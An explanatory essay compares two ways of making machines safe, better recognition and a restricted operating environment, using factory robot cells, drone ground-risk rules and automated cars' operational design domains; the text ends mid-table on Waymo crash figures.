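# Restricting a machine's operating environment instead of improving its recognition, and who bears the risk

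## Two ways to make a machine safe: better recognition or a simpler environment

A household dishwasher is a closed, waterproof box that sprays hot water over whatever its owner has put on the racks. It cannot tell a plate from a tablet computer, but it does not need to, because nobody puts a tablet computer in it. A robot that washed dishes at the kitchen sink would need to tell them apart. It would also have to find the dirty dishes, treat a non-stick pan more gently than a casserole dish, and keep clear of the people in the room.

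Designers can make a potentially harmful machine safer in two ways. They can improve its recognition, meaning its ability to tell apart things it must treat differently, such as a pedestrian and a shadow, or a civilian and a fighter. Or they can restrict where, when, on what or for whom it acts, so that it meets fewer cases it could get wrong. Factories fence off robots, cities keep pedestrians off fast roads, and armies declare areas closed. Companies limit the files and payments open to an AI agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. In each case somebody draws a boundary and relies on it, so the machine inside can be cruder. Whether this is safe depends on who is actually inside the boundary, and whether it is fair depends on who has to stay out and what happens to people who don't.

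### Floridi on enveloping

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the second method "enveloping", which means shaping the surroundings so that a machine of limited ability succeeds in them. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) took the word from robotics, where an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. "Envelope" has since come to mean any bounded set of conditions, physical or digital, within which an operator lets a machine act. An envelope that is an area of land, sea, air or road is called a zone.

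Enveloping used to be confined to factories and to individual appliances, where the box was sold as part of the machine. Floridi argued that it had spread into ordinary life with little notice. If driverless vehicles were getting around with less trouble, he argued, it was because their surroundings had come to suit them, not because anyone had built a machine with real intelligence. He made the same point in a newspaper article, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (Floridi, 2016), noting that manufacturers build artificial environments around the industrial robots that make cars instead of letting them loose in the world.

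The premise about intelligence is weaker now because machines recognise far more than they did in 2011. Designers who once had to restrict a machine's environment now often have an alternative. The argument about surroundings still holds, since even a capable machine makes fewer mistakes in a place arranged for it. But restriction is now more often a choice, so designers may have to justify it.

Floridi's term covers two different changes to a machine's surroundings. The first is to make things easier to recognise. GRASP Lab's *Simple Robots Perform Complex Tasks With Environmental Modifications in IEEE Spectrum* describes how a robot with expensive sensors could go through a building leaving visual markers or radio tags, so that robots with far cheaper sensors could then find their way and identify objects. This doesn't require anyone to leave the building. The second is to remove the things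 that cause difficulty, which means excluding people when they are the difficulty. Putting transmitters in a road's stop signs is a change of the first kind. Closing the road to cyclists is a change of the second kind, as are most restrictions made for safety.

*Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019), a review of ethical methods for connected devices, treats emptying a machine's environment as plainly useful. It counts dedicated lanes for automated vehicles as an envelope, meaning a setting simplified to suit the machine. Among the benefits, it lists a lower chance of unintended situations and the possibility of writing comprehensive rules for a simpler place. It also notes that people generally expect to get out of the way of trains and trams, a benefit that depends on what those people do.

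Floridi warned in 2011 that technologies might reshape both people's surroundings and their ways of thinking, and so "constrain us to adjust to them", because no other arrangement would work as well or, in some cases, at all. He thought people who are aware of enveloping could reject its worst distortions and knowingly accept others where little is at stake or a better design is on its way. In a Syndicate symposium on Floridi's 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Alessandro Blasimme asks whether human beings are the end that enveloping serves or one of its means. Floridi's reply accepts this as the right question. A dishwasher's owner only has to stack the racks properly, but someone who lives where another party wants to run a machine may have to move out.

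### Robbins: from what works to what is acceptable

Floridi described the conditions under which machines succeed. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, turned them into conditions under which machines are acceptable at all. He came to the subject from the problem of opaque algorithms. Nobody can give the specific reasons for a particular decision by a machine-learning system, and many critics want such systems to explain themselves. Robbins thought that this demand would throw away useful tools. A program that spots malignant moles better than dermatologists do may work well precisely because it does not use reasons that a person could articulate. His proposal was to leave the inside of the machine dark and to pin down everything around it, which requires knowledge of five things:

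- its training data, the examples from which the system learned. A skin-cancer program trained mostly on fair skin does poorly on dark skin, and a clinic that knows this can test it first or limit its use;
- its inputs, meaning the combined data from all its sensors. The mole program takes one picture, whereas a driverless car takes in endless combinations;
- its functions, or what the machine is for, without which nobody can measure whether it works;
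- its outputs, everything it is able to do. A car's function is to get from A to B, while its outputs include every swerve and every acceleration;
- its boundaries, the range of situations it should expect. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can walk round one floor and look for trouble. Nobody could do that for a robot that guides blind people through a city.

The five work in combination. If a machine's inputs are unlimited, its outputs have to be harmless. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, can only produce a legal Go move, whatever input it receives. Robbins says a machine that can fire bullets might also be acceptable if its only input is a user's command and its boundary is a bulletproof room. Driverless cars meet neither condition, because their inputs are unlimited and their outputs can be fatal.

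One of Robbins's examples of envelopment is less secure than he suggests. A program listens to emergency calls and reports whether the caller's voice suggests a cardiac arrest. Robbins argues that the worst result, a missed cardiac arrest, leaves the patient no worse off than a call without the program. That holds only if the call handler listens as closely as before. If a "false" on the screen reassures the handler, they may miss a cardiac arrest they would have caught without the program.

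Robbins concludes that deploying a machine is unethical if we know too little about it to build its envelope, or if we know what the envelope would be but it costs too much. He put automated cars in the second group. A complete envelope for them would exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and the cars could never leave it. He attributes to Elon Musk the objection that holding back automated cars will itself cause deaths. Robbins replies that plenty of enveloped machines remain to be built, but that does not really answer the objection. If a partly enveloped car did kill fewer people than human drivers do, banning it would cause deaths too. Carmakers have taken a middle course, the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours in which an automated driving system is designed to work.

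He also concedes that "the envelopes themselves may be unethical". Public money might go into roads for driverless cars while people who cannot afford one make do with crumbling roads. If machines came to rely on sensors implanted in human bodies, they would not detect anyone who refused the implant. Robbins therefore wants the envelope worked out before the machine arrives, so that the public can still decide that it is not worth having. These examples also expose a gap in his list, because all five items are facts about the machine. A full account of them could leave out how many people live inside the boundary, or whether anyone has told them it exists.

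### The arithmetic of encounters and errors

Recognition and restriction reduce harm through different quantities, and a little arithmetic keeps them apart. In the technical sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the risk of an unwanted event is its expectation value: its probability multiplied by some measure of its severity. For a machine that must avoid harming certain people, this becomes

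expected harm = protected people met × chance of misjudging each × severity of each mistake.

"Protected people" are those the machine must not hurt, such as pedestrians for a car or civilians for a weapon. Better recognition lowers the middle term. Restriction lowers the number of people met. (Slowing a machine down, or giving it a weaker arm, lowers the severity, which is the route Robbins takes with AlphaGo's harmless outputs.)

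Take some invented numbers, with every mistake equally severe and counted as one harm.

| Arrangement | Protected people met | Chance of misjudging each | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, no zone | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Zone, no recognition | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Zone and recognition | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

The zone in the second row keeps out 99 of every 100 people, but total harm does not fall, because the operator has switched recognition off and the machine now harms everyone who is left. Keeping both the zone and recognition cuts the harm a hundredfold.

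If the zone divides encounters by a factor *k* and the error rate rises by a factor *m*, expected harm is multiplied by *m*/*k*. The zone therefore reduces expected harm only if *m* is less than *k*, and increases it if *m* is greater.

A machine with no recognition harms everyone it meets, so its expected harm equals the number of protected people in the zone. To break even, the zone must hold no more of them than the recognising machine would have harmed outside. The better the recognition an operator gives up, the emptier the zone has to be. At an error rate of 0.1%, the machine in the first row would harm one person on average, while a machine without recognition would harm ten in the restricted zone. Without recognition, any error in the headcount also changes the expected harm by the same number. If the operator believes that ten people remain and there are really fifty, the machine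 harms fifty, whereas a machine with a 1% recognition error rate would harm 0.5 on average.

There is good evidence that people searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each showed a hazard that called for immediate action. Drivers missed even the most dangerous quarter of the hazards at least twice as often when hazards appeared in 4% of clips as when they appeared in 50%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%.

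Under the rule, these results are fairly reassuring, because inattention reduces the gain from restriction but doesn't cancel it. In the road experiment, encounters fell by a factor of 12.5 and the miss rate at least doubled, which leaves about 16% of the original harm, or somewhat more. In the baggage task, encounters fell by a factor of 50 and the miss rate quadrupled, which leaves 8%.

The remedy for the extra misses depends on their cause. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people become much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell a target from a non-target shows no reliable change. The shift was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to report more extreme results,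 so the size of the average effect is somewhat uncertain, but its direction was consistent. A person supervising a machine in a nearly empty zone can apparently still see as well as before but has learned to expect that nobody will be there.

A detector with a fixed threshold is no more likely to miss a given pedestrian when pedestrians are rare. Large increases in a machine's error rate, *m*, come from people's decisions, such as leaving out the sensor, raising the threshold to avoid false alarms, or counting everything in the zone as a target. Such a decision can raise the error rate from 1% to 100% within hours, an increase that boredom is unlikely to cause in a human operator.

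Road traffic gives another reason to doubt that harm falls in proportion to the number of people exposed. *Safety-in-numbers* (Elvik and Goel, 2019) combined studies of how accidents vary with the number of road users and found coefficients close to 0.40. This means accidents grow roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of road users, so each pedestrian or cyclist is safer when there are more of them. By a long extrapolation, removing nine in ten pedestrians would leave about 40% of the injuries, and each remaining pedestrian would face about four times the earlier risk. *A Transport Policy Whose Injury Impacts May Go Unnoticed* (Elvik, 2019) warns that the mechanism is too poorly understood to call the relationship causal. But if it is even partly causal, clearing most people from a street makes it more dangerous for those who still have to cross.

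### Risk transfer and moral hazard

The formula covers only the people who meet the machine, not those the boundary keeps out, who may be harmed elsewhere. Suppose the 990 people excluded in the example take a detour on which one in 200 suffers a harm of the same severity. That adds about five harms, so the best arrangement in the table produces roughly five in all instead of 0.1. Nearly all of them occur where the operator has no reason to count them.

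This is risk transfer, which lowers the danger to one group by raising it for another. The term is common in insurance, where an insurer agrees to take on a financial loss in return for a premium. A zone can transfer physical danger, often to people who have not agreed to it and get nothing in return. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, distinguishes societal risks, which tend to be imposed on people, from individual risks, which people more or less choose, and finds more ethical controversy in the imposed kind. A pedestrian sent on a detour has not chosen the risk the way a passenger in the car has.

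The economist Paul Krugman, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Hazard*, defines moral hazard as any situation in which one person decides how much risk to take and someone else bears the cost if things go badly. The usual example is the owner of an insured building who takes less care to prevent fires. The problem comes from incentives and doesn't require wickedness. The health economist Mark Pauly, quoted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *The Three Moral Hazards of Health Insurance*, wrote that it has "little to do with morality".

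Risk transfer and moral hazard are easy to confuse because the first often leads to the second. Learn Economics' *Moral hazard* describes a shipowner who buys insurance. The policy moves the financial risk to the insurer when it is signed. Moral hazard arises later, if the payout comes to exceed the ship's value and the owner has less reason to maintain it. If that happens, the insurer loses money and the crew go to sea in a worse ship.

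Risk transfer and moral hazard can each occur alone. A city that closes a street for automated buses may push cyclists onto a more dangerous road while the bus operator stays as careful as ever, which is risk transfer without moral hazard. An operator whose errors have always harmed others may let its sensors deteriorate without moving any boundary, which is moral hazard with no new decision about who is exposed. Risk transfer adds harm to people the formula leaves out, while moral hazard raises the error rate in the formula, because the party able to keep that rate down gains little by doing so. A zone makes both more likely when the people harmed are bystanders, meaning people affected by a system they neither run nor chose to use.

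### Five questions for any zone

The arithmetic and the two economic terms lead to five questions that apply equally to a fenced robot, a closed border and an AI agent's list of permissions.

1. Is the zone really empty? A machine that has given up recognition does harm in proportion to the number of people inside, so everything hangs on a count that somebody made at some particular time. People come back, and some never left.

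2. Do people know where it is? A fence announces itself. A line on a military map or a setting in a piece of software does not, and a boundary known only to the operator keeps nobody out.

3. Can they stay out at a bearable cost? Walking to the next crossing costs a minute; abandoning a harvest may cost a year's income. When staying out is expensive, the people who remain are unlikely to be a random sample. They will tend to be those for whom leaving is hardest, such as the old, the ill and the poor, and they may also be the slowest to get out of a machine's way.

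4. What does the operator presume about someone found inside? A factory can presume that a person behind the fence is there by accident, and stop the robot. In a free-fire zone, an area where an armed force treats whoever is present as a target, the presumption is one of hostility: anyone inside counts as an enemy unless shown to be otherwise. Such a rule can set the error rate for civilians close to 100% even where a soldier or a sensor could have told the difference.

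5. Who pays for a mistake? Payment includes injury and blame as well as money. An operator who has to compensate the injured has a reason to keep looking even in a zone that ought to be empty. Where the injured person bears the loss, and perhaps the blame for having been there, that reason is gone, and the cheapest course for the operator is to trust the boundary and save the price of the sensor.

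## Fenced factory robots and drones over cleared ground

The answers to all five questions are good for a fenced factory robot. Workers lose nothing by staying outside the fence, and few have any reason to go in. If somebody does and the robot fails to stop, the employer usually bears at least part of the cost. The robot can work while sensing almost nothing around it. A traditional welding arm, for example, follows its programmed path whether or not a person is standing in it.

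### How a robot cell protects people

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, distinguishes in its technical manual between a robot's maximum space, which is everything the arm could reach, and its restricted space, the smaller volume to which mechanical stops or software confine it. The fence must stand outside the restricted space, with room for the tool and whatever it is holding, or the robot could hit someone on the other side.

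People still need to get in, if only to pick up a dropped part, so the fence has a gate with an interlock, a switch that detects whether the gate is closed. Opening the gate breaks a safety circuit and the robot stops. A cut wire, the most common fault, breaks the same circuit and also stops the robot. A heavy arm takes time to come to rest, so the designer must either put the gate far enough away that nobody can reach the arm before it stops, or fit a lock that holds the gate shut until the arm is still. Closing the gate must not restart the robot. Somebody has to press a reset button outside the fence, where they can see that the cell is empty.

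A stopped robot may still have power. In many cells the motors hold the arm in position so that production can resume quickly, which is safe enough for someone fetching a part but not for someone working on the machine. Repairs require lockout, in which the worker switches off every source of energy, padlocks each switch in the off position and keeps the key. The worker then makes safe any energy left in the machine, which according to OSHA can remain in capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders. Finally, the worker tries to start the robot to confirm that it has no power. If several people are working inside, each adds a padlock, so nobody can restore the power until the last of them has come out.

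At no stage does the robot have to detect a person. The switch detects a gate, and the padlock acts on the power supply.

Some jobs have to be done with the power on. A programmer often teaches a robot its movements from inside the fence, using a handheld control called a teach pendant. For protection, the robot is usually limited to 250 millimetres per second and moves only while the programmer keeps a switch half-pressed. It stops if the programmer lets go or clenches the hand in fright. OSHA warns that in a large and complex system the programmer may activate the wrong function while standing within reach of the robot's arm.

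The international standard for these arrangements is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as a partly completed machine. Part 2 covers the finished application and the cell around it, from integration and commissioning through maintenance to decommissioning (ISO, 2025). The division makes sense because the maker of a bare arm cannot know what tool, task or surroundings it will have, and so cannot know how dangerous it will be. The 2011 edition left part of this implicit. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the new Part 2 treats the application and the cell separately and expressly covers the parts being handled, the intended use and the safeguards. It also adds cybersecurity requirements, since an intruder who can change a robot's software limits can change where it is allowed to move. ISO's scope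 statement excludes military and law-enforcement robots.

### Who still dies

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives the fullest American count. The national census of fatal work injuries has no code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them the robot hit the victim while moving under its own power, and 34 involved robots fixed in place.

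Deaths stayed low, at between seven and nine in each five-year period, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has probably fallen, although the installation figures are global and Layne believes the keyword search missed some deaths.

Maintenance appears in 24 of the 41 descriptions. Seventeen of those specify the work, which in 12 cases was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These counts are lower bounds, because a short description may omit what the victim was doing. The share of descriptions that mentioned maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, when the census allowed longer entries. The later figure is probably closer to the true share.

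Jams and dirty sensors are dangerous because a stopped robot may be waiting for a signal, such as one that a part has arrived, and a worker who frees the part or wipes the sensor may trigger it. Layne describes a robotic platform that struck a worker after somebody unintentionally tripped a light sensor, and a laser-guided forklift that reactivated and crushed a worker who was pulling debris from it. In a death that US investigators examined in 1984, a worker entered a die-casting cell without shutting off the power. According to OSHA's *Robotics*, the robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole.

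Layne does not count how many victims were inside the fence. Only ten descriptions mention a cell, a cage or a light curtain (a row of beams that stops the machine when something breaks one), and a mention does not establish which side the victim was on. But clearing a jam in a fenced robot is hard to do from outside, so many of the 24 were probably inside. The fence did not protect another group of victims. Seven deaths involved mobile robots, and the census classed four of the 41 victims as pedestrians in vehicle incidents.

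In 2015 two technicians were installing a robot at a Volkswagen plant near Kassel, one inside the safety cage and one outside. The robot struck the man inside and pressed him against a metal plate, and he later died, Fortune (2015) reported. His colleague was unharmed. In the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, Patrick Davison, who directed standards for an industry body, says that serious injuries during production are very unlikely and that most accidents happen during installation, maintenance and troubleshooting. The industry has an interest in saying so, but Layne's figures are largely consistent with his account.

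A death in South Korea in November 2023 attracted more attention because it seemed to be a failure of recognition. A robot at a packing plant in South Gyeongsang province was lifting boxes of peppers onto a pallet when it seized a man and crushed him against a conveyor belt. The Korea Times (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency and the police, reported that the machine had apparently identified him as a box. A day later, another police official rejected that account, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). The official said that the robot's sensors were meant to find boxes, and that security video indicated the man had walked up to it holding one.

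If the official was right, the sensor correctly detected a box, but the machine could not register that a person was holding it. A better box detector would not have prevented the death. Cutting the power would have saved him, but he worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check this one's sensors, which is difficult with the power off. That job calls for the slow speed and the half-pressed switch. Neither CBS nor the Associated Press' *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023) reported whether the robot had a fence. The Associated Press did report that early evidence pointed to human error, while police were still investigating the machine's design. Calling it human error blames the dead man, although a designer can foresee that someone testing a box-handling robot will carry a box to it.

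So most of the remaining risk seems to fall on the few people who install and repair the robots. The fence kept nearly everyone else away, but it did not transfer risk to these workers, who would have to work beside the arm anyway. In terms of the harm formula, very few people meet the machine, but a live robot without sensors does not detect any of them.

Moral hazard can still arise when a jam stops the line. A full lockout takes time, so the employer gains from a quick restart, while the technician risks being crushed. The law can partly correct this. In July 2026 a Queensland court sentenced a food-packaging manufacturer after a robotic arm reactivated, knocked a worker over and broke three of the worker's ribs. The company pleaded guilty to exposing its workers to a risk of death or serious injury (Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor, 2026).

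### Robots that share the floor

Collaborative robots work next to people without a fence, so their designers have to bring back some of the recognition that the fence made unnecessary. One method is speed and separation monitoring. Laser scanners or cameras measure the distance to anyone nearby, and the robot slows down or stops before that distance becomes too short. The rules come from a specification called ISO/TS 15066, which the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 has absorbed. The minimum distance is the sum of four parts:

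minimum distance = person's travel while the robot reacts and stops + robot's travel while reacting + robot's travel while stopping + an allowance for outstretched limbs and measurement error.

Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and needs another 0.3 seconds to stop. The specification assumes a person walks at 1.6 metres per second unless the system measures their real speed, so the person covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The arm covers 0.10 metres while reacting and 0.15 while braking. With an allowance of 0.30 metres, the robot has to keep 1.19 metres away. If it slows to a quarter of that speed and can then stop in 0.1 seconds, 0.66 metres is enough. It can therefore work at full speed while nobody is near, slow down when someone approaches, and stop if they come closer.

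The robot can treat anything unexpected as a person, so the scanner doesn't have to tell a worker from a trolley, and a false alarm only loses a few seconds of production. Failing to detect a worker is much worse, since there is no fence to keep the worker away from the robot. Detecting a body may not be enough. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports to OSHA, finds a need for guards and for collision-avoidance systems that detect individual limbs. It also singles out finger amputations as the injury to mitigate once contact has occurred.

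Another method allows contact but limits its force, which makes each mistake less severe. A sharp tool can remove this benefit. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments by the German Aerospace Center with a lightweight robot, some of them with a screwdriver, a knife or a needle attached. The researchers drove the robot into soft material such as lamb tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tool penetrated deep into the tissue. A light arm is safe only with a suitable tool, which is another reason to assess the whole application under the standard.

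Removing the fence also puts everyone who works in that part of the building within the robot's reach all day, instead of only a few technicians. The deaths Layne studied appear to have mostly involved traditional robots, so they are poor evidence of how safe unfenced robots are.

### SORA: scoring the ground under a drone

European rules give drone operators a great deal of credit for clearing the ground beneath a flight. Flights in the "specific" category usually go through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). These flights are too risky for the basic drone rules but do not need the certification that an airliner does. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, wrote SORA and released version 2.5 as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted that version in September 2025 through *ED Decision 2025/018/R*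 (2025), which also leaves the older version 2.0 in force.

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. The operator first looks up a ground risk class from 1 to 10, which rises with the drone's size and maximum speed and with the number of people per square kilometre below. In most cases, one point corresponds to about a tenfold difference in the number of people at risk. The operator may then subtract points for precautions such as a parachute. The final class and the risk of hitting another aircraft together determine an assurance level from I to VI. At higher levels, the operator must provide more proof that the drone will stay under control.

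Take a drone three metres across with a top speed of 35 metres per second, in airspace where it will seldom meet other aircraft.

| Where the same drone flies | Ground risk class | Assurance level | Proof required of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a suburban town | 6 | V | Type certificate from EASA |
| Over the town, with credit for ground observation | 5 | IV | Design verification report from EASA |
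| Over a controlled ground area | 1 | II | Designer's own statement, if the authority accepts it |

Ground observation, which means watching for people below during the flight and steering away from them, earns one point, while clearing the ground earns five. An operator who has cleared the ground cannot earn more points by adding other measures to reduce the number of people exposed, because EASA treats controlled ground as the lowest that number can go. Clearing the ground replaces a good deal of engineering, just as a fence lets a factory use a robot that cannot see. The drone may be one that nobody has shown to be reliable enough to fly over a town.

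Safety then depends on the ground staying clear. EASA makes the operator fully responsible for that, and the authority may ask for evidence. The cleared area must extend beyond the planned route to include a margin in which the pilot can correct a deviation and, outside that, a buffer in which an out-of-control drone should come down. The simplest rule makes the buffer as wide as the drone's flying height. SORA also allows for a drone that leaves this area altogether, which a robot bolted to the floor cannot do. The operator must examine the surrounding land out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at full speed, which is 6.3 kilometres for this drone. The more people live or gather there, the stronger the systems that keep the drone inside its boundary may have to be.

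For ground that the operator has not cleared, the score relies on population maps. EASA points out that maps based on census data typically show commercial, industrial and recreational areas as unpopulated, even where they are crowded for part of the day. Authorities can require corrections. SORA scores only the danger of death and leaves disruption to a community for the authority to consider separately, so closing a path to walkers for a month does not affect the drone's score.

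EASA defines a controlled ground area as one where only "involved" persons are present, so it need not be empty. The safety target does not cover these people. The operator has to protect them by other means, and they must have agreed to the risk. If "involved" were defined loosely, an operator could treat an occupied field as controlled by declaring everyone in it a participant.

According to EASA's *Who is an 'uninvolved person'?* (2020), people count as involved only if they have explicitly consented, have received instructions and safety precautions from the operator or pilot, and are free to watch the drone and get out of its way. A notice on a concert ticket is not enough, because the operator needs each person's consent and must make sure they understand the risk. A driver passing under a drone is uninvolved, since the drone could distract them and cause a crash without touching the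 car. In *Flying Drones close to people*, EASA counts every crowd as uninvolved because people packed tightly together cannot run, and it expects involved people not to be eating or talking on the phone.

The last condition is unusual because it makes a person's status depend on what they are doing at that moment as well as on what they have agreed to. In a factory, it would exclude many of the people most at risk. A technician with both hands in a jammed gripper is trained and has accepted the job, but cannot watch the arm while clearing the jam. Lockout protects that technician because it does not depend on anyone's attention.

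## Automated cars: limits the car enforces and limits left to the driver

An automated car shares public roads with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, most of whom know nothing about its limits, so it can't be fenced and padlocked like a robot cell. Carmakers instead confine the car by specifying its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it may drive itself. In some cars, such as Waymo's driverless taxis, the software checks those conditions and stops the car when they no longer hold. In others, the maker lists the conditions in the owner's manual and relies on the driver to respect them, as Tesla did with Autopilot for most of its history.

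### How a carmaker writes an ODD

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard for classifying driving automation published by the engineering association SAE International. SAE International (2021) defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day and the kind of road or traffic. One example in the standard is a driverless truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, following a fixed route and only in daylight.

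J3016 also sorts systems into levels according to who does the driving. At Levels 1 and 2, a person drives while the system helps with steering, speed or both. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures, so anyone on board is a passenger. All four levels have an ODD. A Level 5 car would have none, because it could go wherever a competent human driver could.

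ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* sets out a standard list of conditions and a format for writing them down. A much shortened ODD for a city taxi, with invented limits, might look like this.

| Condition | Limit | How the car can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 60 square miles of one city | Satellite position and landmarks, matched to a stored map |
| Road type | City streets, no freeways | The same map |
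| Speed | Roads with limits up to 45 mph | The map and its own speedometer |
| Weather | Rain, but no snow, ice or flooding | Forecasts and its own sensors |
| Light | Day and night, but no low sun shining into the cameras | Clock, heading and the camera image |

All the conditions must hold at once. The car can check the first three from a map, almost as simply as a factory gate switch detects an open gate. Restriction still depends on recognition for the last two, because the car must tell a flooded road from a wet one to detect that it has reached its limit.

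Hawkins's guide for engineers, *Defining the operating environment*, attributes most limits to one of two weaknesses. Either the sensors cannot perceive the scene, as when bright sun strikes a camera at an angle, or the car cannot act reliably, as when ice lengthens its stopping distance. Hawkins advises makers to start with a coarse description of the environment and add detail wherever tests or experience show that it affects the car, because a description of everything would be too large to use. Published checklists help, but none guarantees that the operational design domain (ODD) is complete, and engineers may never test for a condition the maker forgot.

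SAE notes that a maker may set a car's operational design domain (ODD) for business reasons, such as expected revenue, so the boundary does not always show where the car is safe. The maker also assigns the automation level, based on what it intended to build, and SAE says no set of tests could verify that level conclusively.

An automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in, can separate it from people, as a factory fence does. Driverless airport shuttles, for example, have run for decades on fixed tracks with barriers that keep people off. But ASAM, a standards association, gives the example of a low-speed shuttle whose ODD includes pedestrians and cyclists on an urban route, where it meets as many people as any other vehicle. An ODD for city streets mainly makes the car less likely to misjudge each person, by excluding snow, glare and other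 conditions in which it would make more mistakes.

### Leaving the domain safely

Conditions change during a journey, so a safe car must handle leaving its ODD as well as drive well inside it. Hawkins asks the maker to show that the car detects when the ODD's conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state.

When a Level 3 system is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, it asks the person in the driver's seat to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they respond. At 60 mph, a car covers about 270 metres in ten seconds. A Level 4 system cannot rely on anyone responding, so it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* defines as a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car might pull onto the shoulder,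 return to its depot or simply stop in its lane.

An automated car does not have to stop every time its operating conditions change. SAE describes a Level 3 system that needs visible lane markings and reaches a short stretch where they have worn away. The system can continue for a while by using its map and following the car in front. If the markings are missing for longer, it prompts the driver to take over.

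Stopping a factory robot usually removes the danger, but a car that stops in a fast lane may endanger the people behind it. The maker therefore has to choose roads partly by how safely the car could stop on them, and a road without a shoulder may need to stay outside the ODD even if the car can drive along it well.

SAE expects all Level 3 and 4 systems to monitor their own limits and prevent use outside them. It doesn't expect this of Level 1 and 2 systems, which the driver decides whether to switch on.

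### What regulators require in late 2026

Regulators have sometimes written the operational design domain (ODD) themselves. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without supervision. It permits the system only on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and ban pedestrians and cyclists, so most of the people a car might fail to recognise should not be there.

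In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved a broader set of rules, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered Regulation 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months, and it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

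Japan's representative, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), said the new rules give more weight to the maker's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service than to pass-or-fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough to use. A parallel text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires testing in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Relying on the maker's evidence suits a car whose ODD may be anything from a campus to a city, but regulators then have to judge an argument instead of checking a test result.

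The United States has joined the agreement behind the parallel text but not the one behind Regulation 185. The parallel text would bind American carmakers only after federal regulators wrote it into their own rules. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal standard sets an automated car's ODD or requires a regulator to approve it in advance. Federal regulators oversee automated cars mostly through crash reports and recalls. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) but not the miles their cars drive, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most companies.

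California is stricter. To offer driverless cars to the public, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles. In its application, it must state the ODD and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves in areas outside it. A state law passed in 2024, with duties that apply from July 2026, also lets police send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule. Emergency officials can change where the cars may drive while they are on the road, by ordering a fleet to leave or avoid an area. The company has two minutes to pass on the instruction.

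These requirements do not cover driver assistance. Regulators are generally strictest about operating limits for cars that already enforce them. California's permits cover only Level 3 and above, and CTV News reported that the new UN framework also excludes assisted systems. A separate UN regulation, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance and focuses on keeping the driver engaged.

### Waymo's domain and its crash record

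Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started limited operation in Austin in 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Phoenix has wide suburban streets and dry weather, while San Francisco has fog, steep hills and far more pedestrians. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo opened freeways to passengers in some cities in November 2025, after years of limiting their rides to surface streets.

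Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. It covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes in which | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone died or suffered a serious injury | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
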